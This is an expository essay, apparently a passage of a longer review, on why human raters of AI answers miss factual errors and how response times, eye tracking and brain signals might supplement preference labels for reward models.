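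A low weight for factual errors might mean that people miss them or just don't mind them. To find out which, Hosking and colleagues collected another 1,500 answers. Without telling the crowdworkers, they instructed the models to sound authoritative or unsure in some answers, and to use complex or simple language in others. They also checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They thought that answers written in an unsure tone contained more factual errors than the ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the unsure answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

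The researchers knew what they were testing and were not experts on every topic, so their labels are only an estimate of the truth. They also measured a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how good people thought it was. This does not show that the tone caused the high ratings, since a good answer may also justify a more assertive tone. The tests in which the researchers deliberately changed the tone are better evidence of its effect.

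Raters also find it hard to judge one quality at a time. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts independently of the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick overall impression that influences their answers to more specific questions. If so, asking people to rate accuracy separately only partly helps.

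Most of the crowdworkers who missed errors probably did not know the relevant facts and did not look them up. None of this shows that they had an unspoken sense of the errors. Hosking and colleagues note that annotators look for shortcuts, and that checking a fact takes far more effort than noticing a refusal. Raters who marked the same answers agreed much better about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

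Raters seem to do better when they have help with checking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement rates for several ways of labelling pairs of answers. People working without AI tools reached 81% on objective tasks such as mathematics and 76% on more subjective ones, while AI models working alone reached 75% and 63%. When people guided the models and the models could look up relevant examples, the rates rose to 93% and 84%. Compared with people alone, the gain was 12 points on objective tasks and 8 on subjective ones, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from checking facts.

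Raters who often agree with one another can still be inaccurate. *TaP* (2025) reports that, on 300 pairs, human raters agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time and AI raters more than 90%. The AI raters may have been more accurate, or they may have shared more of the same habits.

Raters are least reliable when the choice is close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs with a "much better" answer. This makes the test less noisy, but it leaves out the subtle differences that increasingly distinguish good models.

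### How much error a reward model can tolerate

Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs after deliberately reversing some of the raters' choices, to measure the effect of mistaken choices. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank faster, halving when about 16% of the choices were wrong, or 33% for a larger model. A developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the early damage.

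Reversing the choices in the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is concerning because raters are least consistent on close calls. But the test was harsher than real life, because raters who guessed on every close call would get only about half of them wrong.

The experiment tests random and targeted reversals of existing choices and measures damage against other choices from the same dataset, so it cannot detect mistakes that the raters shared. If raters consistently overlooked errors in confident answers, a reward model could predict their choices very accurately and still reward the errors.

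### Response times

If raters sense more than they say, developers might learn something from how long raters take to choose. Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person weighing two answers gathers evidence bit by bit. A running total rises when the evidence favours one answer and falls when it favours the other, with some random movement up and down. The person chooses when the total reaches an upper or lower limit.

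The model has two main quantities. The strength of the preference, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the preferred answer. The threshold, *a*, is the distance from the starting point to either limit, so a cautious person has a higher threshold. If the random movement has a standard size of 1, then:

chance of choosing the preferred answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

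The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The table gives the results for a threshold of 1.

| Preference strength (v) | Chance of choosing the preferred answer | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The last two rows show why response times could be useful. People with preferences of 2 and 3 make almost identical choices, so a researcher would need hundreds of repeated choices to tell them apart, but their average decision times differ by nearly a third. When preferences are weak, choices vary enough to be informative on their own.

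*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) turned this idea into a method for finding a person's favourite among many options when the total time for answering questions is limited. The method relies on the fact that, under the two formulas, the average choice divided by the average time equals v / a, where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. In simulations based on three sets of real choices, the method found the best option more reliably when it used times as well as choices. Times helped most when preferences were strong and little when they were weak, as the formulas predict.

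The conditions in those simulations suited the method. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and then used it to generate new choices and response times, so the simulated people behaved as the method assumed. None of the choices were between AI answers. The researchers also warn that response times may be unreliable when crowdworkers' attention wanders. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extended the approach to training reward models, with experiments on preferences between images.

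Response times might also help when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer answer A (a strength of 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B (a strength of 3), all with a threshold of 1. A will win about 51% of the choices, but the average preference is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.55, which favours B. A developer can't see this from the choices alone, but most of the raters who pick B take about a third as long as the raters who slightly prefer A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer can recover the average preference from choices and times, even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice.

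The proof assumes that all raters have the same threshold. A cautious rater with a threshold of 2 and a preference of 1 chooses the preferred answer 98.2% of the time, as often as the person in the table with a preference of 2, but takes four times as long. Echenique and colleagues discuss ways to adjust for this. They tested the method on artificial data and on choices between rewards at different times, but not on ratings of AI answers, because the standard datasets do not record how long raters took. Whether a few strong preferences should outweigh many weak ones is also a question of values, not statistics.

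The most direct test on AI answers is *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which used a dataset of paired AI answers rated by 227 crowdworkers, with four ratings per pair. The researchers trained reward models to treat some preferences as stronger than others, and compared three ways of judging that strength. Response times were not useful, even when the researchers compared them only with the same rater's other response times. Asking raters whether a preference was slight or clear improved accuracy on a separate test by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Using the agreement among the four raters improved it by 3.0 points.

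Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times failed because raters spent much of the recorded time explaining their choices and answering other questions. Reading time is another likely problem. Someone choosing between two snacks may spend most of the response time deciding, but a rater comparing two long answers spends most of it reading, so a slow response may mean only that the answers were long. Starting the clock when the rater has finished reading could help, but many people will have decided by then.

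Fast choices can be wrong. If an assertive tone makes a false answer seem clearly better, raters will probably choose it quickly. A reward model trained with extra weight on fast choices would then learn the mistake more thoroughly.

### Gaze

Eye movements show which words a rater dwells on, so they might indicate where something bothered her. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of AI answers and chose between them. On average, readers spent longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. The effect size was about 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. If the differences follow a bell curve, always guessing that the answer read more slowly was the rejected one would be right about 58% of the time.

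Even that figure does not measure how much a reader's eye movements add to her own verdict, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the dataset's original raters, not from the people whose eyes they recorded. Word length does not explain why people read the rejected answers more slowly, since those answers used shorter words on average, and shorter words normally take less time to read. But a reader may slow down because an answer is confusing, badly written or surprising, not only because it is wrong.

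*Seeing Eye to AI*, a related study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, reports much larger gains without recording raters' eye movements. The researchers used programs that predict how long a typical reader would look at each word, and gave these predictions to reward models along with the text. With one version of Llama 3, accuracy rose from 65.5% to as much as 71.5% on one dataset and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another.

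The programs calculate the predicted gaze from the answer, not from a particular rater's eye movements, so these gains do not show that raters' eyes reveal unspoken reactions, such as sensing an error. The predicted gaze may help by pointing the reward model to the words that people usually find important or difficult. The test sets were small, with 416 and 364 pairs, and the reward models had learned from only a few thousand examples. A model that starts close to guessing has more room to improve than the reward models developers normally use.

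The two studies together also suggest that predicted gaze is a poor substitute for recorded gaze. When the researchers applied a gaze-prediction program to the answers that the 24 people had read, it produced smaller differences in gaze between preferred and rejected answers than the recordings showed. For the answers on which all the readers agreed, the recorded differences were statistically significant, but the predicted ones were not.

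### Brain signals

Researchers have tried using brain signals as feedback mainly with robots. When people see a robot make a wrong move, electrodes on their scalp pick up an error-related potential, an ERP that follows a perceived error. People produce it automatically, so they don't have to press a button or interrupt the robot. A computer can try to recognise the signal after each move and count it as negative feedback.

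In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019), feedback from human brain signals helped a robot learn to navigate better than with ordinary rewards alone, even though the computer often misclassified the signals. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) extended the method to a robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster with brain feedback than with a reward only for completing the task, and with some settings it also succeeded more often.

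A robot's wrong turn is visible at a particular moment, and the person watching knows where the robot should go. An error in a written answer may take a paragraph to emerge, and it produces no signal in a reader who doesn't recognise it. Grammar experiments also average brain responses to dozens of sentences to get a clear ERP, while a rater usually reads each answer once. The robot studies can tolerate misread signals because the robot learns from many moves.

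*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out that many such systems need calibration for each user, which makes them hard to use on a large scale. Eye-tracking also requires special equipment, which adds to the cost. Recordings of a person's gaze or brain activity raise privacy concerns that a mouse click does not. Raters would have to trust their employer not to use the data for anything else, such as checking whether they are tired.

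Pupil size illustrates how little a single recording can reveal. In the picture-swap experiments, it clearly differed on average between swapped and correct pictures. But when Grassi and colleagues used pupil size to classify individual pictures, they were right only 65.5% of the time in one experiment and 60.8% in the other. Pupil size was also no better than chance at predicting which swaps a person had reported, which would be expected if people had noticed many of the unreported swaps too.

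The most serious problem with online measures, such as eye tracking and brain recordings, is that they can also miss errors. Cheaper and more precise equipment would not solve this. Readers barely slow down at some agreement errors that they would reject on reflection, and they read some sentences more easily when a necessary verb is missing. A smooth, confident paragraph containing a false claim could have a similar effect, and the rater's eye movements and brain responses would then be consistent with her mistaken verdict.

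### Better ways to collect verdicts

The evidence supports improving the questions and working conditions before adding sensors. Comparing two answers is a good basic method, provided they appear in random order. The sentence experiments suggest that comparison will work better when the answers are closely matched. To test whether raters notice a particular kind of error, a developer could add the error to a copy of an answer and ask which version is better. Length and style would then have no effect on the choice.

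Having several people rate each pair is also worthwhile, at least for part of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a reward model that used agreement among raters matched an ordinary one with about 30% fewer pairs. That saving alone would not cover the cost of buying four ratings per pair instead of one, but the extra ratings also show which choices are close, where a single rating is least reliable. They cannot correct an error that most raters share, so some pairs should go to people with relevant expertise.

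Raters should judge factual accuracy separately from overall quality. They should be allowed to look things up and be paid enough to make that worth their time. Hosking and colleagues recommend precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable raters to limit the influence of first impressions. Raters also need an easy way to report that something seems wrong, even if they cannot say what. People who think an oddity is part of the task may not mention it unless someone asks.

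The evidence for giving raters time to reflect is less direct. People who stop to look for the subject of a sentence can overcome agreement attraction, and the native speakers in the tone experiment caught far more errors when the tone did not distract them. Wu recommends that raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test whether this improves their judgments. Deliberating longer could even make some judgments worse, if raters abandon a sound impression because they cannot explain it.

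To test whether raters miss errors they know enough to catch, a developer could plant errors in some of the answers. Raters would give a quick verdict, then reread the answers and choose again, some of them with a search tool. If raters catch more errors on the second reading without the tool, they could have reported more than their first verdict showed. If only the search tool helps, they didn't know the facts, and neither more time nor eye tracking would have helped.
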